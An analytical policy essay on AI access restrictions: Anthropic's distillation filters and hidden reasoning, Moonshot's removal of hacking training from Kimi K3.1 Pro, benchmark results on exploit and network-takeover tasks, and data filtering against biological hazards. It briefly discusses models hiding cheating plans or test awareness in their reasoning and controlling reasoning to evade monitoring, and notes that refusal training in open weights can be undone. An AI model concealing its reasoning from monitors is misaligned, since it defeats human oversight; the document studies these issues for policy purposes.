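Anthropic bans competing models by contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it and so gives a company less power than a patent would. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms. It could also sue, but it would normally have to prove a breach and, to win substantial damages, a loss. That would be difficult against a university that had trained a small model for a paper. A foreign company using false names may be out of reach of American courts.

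A filter makes these legal questions less important in practice, because it enforces the ban before any court has decided what counts as a competing model. It also applies equally to researchers who may have a good legal defence and those who have none.

Lambert proposed a programme that would give academics and people at nonprofits access without the safeguards, after checking who they are. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to offer one. Its existing programmes and its announced plans for wider access cover only security and the life sciences. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic named only those two fields when it explained which safeguards it relaxes for vetted users of Mythos. Access to Mythos may therefore not help an AI researcher with this restriction.

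Vetting should be easier here than in biology. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, which few universities have, so Anthropic could use an applicant's computing power as evidence of what they could do with the help. The best argument against exempting academics is that they publish their work, and a rival company could use a better training method as soon as it appeared. Anthropic could partly address this by approving individual projects, such as studies of how models fail or how to monitor them.

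### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

Anthropic's defences against distillation also hinder safety researchers, because customers see only a summary of Claude's reasoning. The full reasoning can reveal a model's plan to cheat or its awareness of being tested, and a summary may leave out the one sentence that shows this.

Researchers can't easily get around this by asking the model to write out its thoughts in the answer. Anthropic's documentation says that prompts asking for a scratchpad before the answer, or for a field labelled "reasoning" in structured output, commonly trigger the filter against extracting reasoning. Both are ordinary techniques in experiments on language models. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these refusals and tells users to change the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation. But an explanation written for the user is a different kind of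 evidence from the notes the model worked with.

Anthropic's own findings show why outside study would be useful. Anthropic described Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The public has to rely largely on Anthropic and the testers it invites for such findings, and even those testers may see too little. METR wrote that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

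Publishing all of Claude's reasoning would help distillers, so Anthropic has a good reason not to. Giving a few vetted safety researchers full records from a limited number of conversations would be much less risky, because distillation requires far more material than a study of monitoring does.

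## Kimi K3.1 Pro and restrictions on models anyone can download

Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters work because every request passes through computers that the developer controls. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave up that control on 4 November 2026, when it published the weights (the trained parameters) of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot cannot check what people ask their own copies, close a user's account or take the model back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse requests.

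Open weights have advantages for people whom filters hinder. A bank that could not accept Anthropic's 30-day storage rule can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone or risking that a supplier will change or withdraw the model. But a developer that wants to limit such a model has to do most of the work before release.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with a lot of extra training. During this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the general training data contained some security material and that the reinforcement learning exercises included security tasks. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour solves a task. Moonshot removed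 both the security material and the security tasks from the training of the version it published, and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of Linux, with the software's defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Because of the hint, the test shows how well a model exploits flaws but reveals very little about how well it finds them. Constantin (2026) reported these scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

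| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But it reversed only a sixth of the 57.2 points that the extra training had added to Kimi K3's score.

One likely reason is that hacking skill develops from programming skill, as it did in Mythos Preview, and Moonshot left its model's programming training unchanged. K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security.

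Moonshot's aim was also modest. It says it does not want open-weight models to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still weaker than proprietary models released three or more months earlier. By its own figures, the removal also lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it, so on this test an attacker gains nothing by switching from DeepSeek's model to K3.1 Pro. However, if every developer only has to stay behind what is already available, hacking ability can rise with each release without anyone breaking the rule. The comparison with proprietary models is also too generous to Moonshot, because the public could use the strongest proprietary models only through filters.

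Outside testers found K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted users. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the results. Kimi took over a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

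A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck, and nobody was defending the networks. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The removal therefore did not keep the model below the level at which American developers restrict access, although Kimi might have done even better without it.

### What defenders lost

Defenders lost some help with proving that a flaw is exploitable. K3.1 Pro may also have become worse at reviewing or repairing software, because Moonshot removed security material in general, and models also learn to recognise weak code from material about attacks. A test of exploits does not measure those skills.

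Removing part of a model's training affects every user equally. Anthropic can switch off a filter for a hospital's security team, but Moonshot cannot restore the missing training for a team that has downloaded the model. Moonshot could run the full version on its own computers for vetted customers, though they would lose the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

Even so, independent researchers blocked by Fable's filter probably benefit overall from K3.1 Pro. Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old software that rarely gets a security review, and these teams can use the model without applying for access or having their conversations stored. A model with an 81% success rate and no refusals is more useful to them than a better model that refuses their requests.

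### Removing hazardous biology

Removal may work better in biology, where dangerous work depends more on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents. To test this in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. They found that material by searching for suspicious terms and then having a small AI model check the documents that contained them.

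The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to reverse the protection, it held up more than ten times as well as existing methods that developers apply after training. But the models could still use hazardous information if somebody supplied it in a prompt or a search tool found it, so the protection is weaker for an agent with internet access.

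Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same year in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data cut a model's margin over random guessing on harmful questions by a third, while preserving its useful abilities.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual words and word fragments from the training data weakened the model's medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to its other knowledge. The method was more effective on larger models. With filtering, the largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine.

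These results are more encouraging than Moonshot's, but they come from much smaller models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many. A model that reasons well may work out part of what its training data left out. Anthropic's distillation research is consistent with this, since its student models improved at biology after training on exchanges that contained little biology. Results on written questions are also weak evidence of how much a model would help in a laboratory.

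How much the restrictions hinder ordinary biology depends on what the developer removes. A model without instructions for making a virus more dangerous can still be useful to most biologists. If the developer also removes the general literature on how viruses infect cells, vaccine researchers lose a good assistant, and no vetting programme can restore it.

### Schneier's argument

Removal matters more if open-weight models are close behind closed ones. The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier assumed in June that they were less than a year behind, in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security. He was writing about the US export-control order on Fable 5, and argued that the danger came from the general rise in AI ability, not from any one model, so a ban "only serves to delay the problem for a short while".

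Schneier considered the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work, as important as the model. After Anthropic announced Mythos, programmers built harnesses that got similar results from weaker models. He cited a company in Prague that used a much smaller and cheaper model to replicate the few Anthropic security results that outsiders could check. If a better harness can make up for a weaker model, attackers may not have to wait for the next open-weight release.

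This leads to a case against restricting closed models. Attackers can switch to an open-weight model after a few months, while honest users of the closed model have to put up with its filters until they are removed.

Recent estimates put open-weight models well under a year behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each major open-weight release a public proprietary model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. The lag was 64 days for K3.1 Pro and between 71 and 175 days for several other leading releases. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because the lag grows until the next open-weight release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* project puts the average lag since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length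 of tasks the models can complete. Raschka notes that proprietary developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead could be longer.

AISI estimated in July that the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. K3.1 Pro fits this range, since its weights came out nearly five months after Mythos 5. That is longer than its 64-day lag in general ability, perhaps partly because of the removed training data. Distillation may also shorten the lag less in hacking than in other areas. The Decoder raised the possibility that Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because it had learned from Claude's filtered answers. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

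Schneier is therefore right about the delay, but as long as closed models stay ahead, filters keep each new generation's abilities from attackers for several months. His argument is strong against filters that remain after downloadable models catch up. Once anyone can download a model that hacks as well as Mythos 5, blocking the same work on Fable 5 protects very little, and the developer should loosen the filter.

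### What a delay of months is worth

The usual reply to Schneier is that defenders can use the restricted models to find and repair software flaws during the months of delay. Schneier allowed that a delay might be useful, but he wanted governments to spend it agreeing on a common response and saw no institution able to organise one. Repairs don't depend on such an agreement, since a browser maker can fix a flaw this month even if nobody has settled how to govern AI.

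The weakness in this reply is that publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. A head start therefore helps only if the repair is installed quickly, and hospitals and factories are often slow to install updates. The Record's Martin quotes a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's closed ones in 2027, which leaves such organisations little time.

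According to Martin, Anthropic announced on 8 December that Claude would no longer help any customer try to break encryption. Replacing a widely used encryption method usually takes years, so the lag of a few months leaves only enough time to start.

Biology is an even harder case because developers generally cannot make a vaccine against a new disease until they know the pathogen, and even the fastest vaccines have taken most of a year to test and approve. Four months could help governments extend DNA order screening or improve outbreak detection, but these measures depend more on laws and budgets than on access to a better model. The lag estimates also may not apply to biology, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests.

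Delaying attackers' access to AI help in biology has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because the added risk starts later. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model added an average of 1,000 deaths a year by making a deliberate epidemic more likely. If filters kept its help from attackers for four months, until an open-weight model offered the same help, they would save about 333 lives on average. This benefit would come only once per generation of models, and delays to medical research could cancel it.

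The reply therefore applies only weakly to biology, where filters on closed models are not enough on their own. Open-weight developers would also have to leave the most hazardous material out of their training data. They have better reasons to do so in biology than in hacking, because the method seems to work better there, a released model cannot be recalled, and defenders have no quick fix. If they left it out, open-weight models might fall further behind closed ones in dangerous biology than in other fields, and the filters on closed models would protect people for longer.
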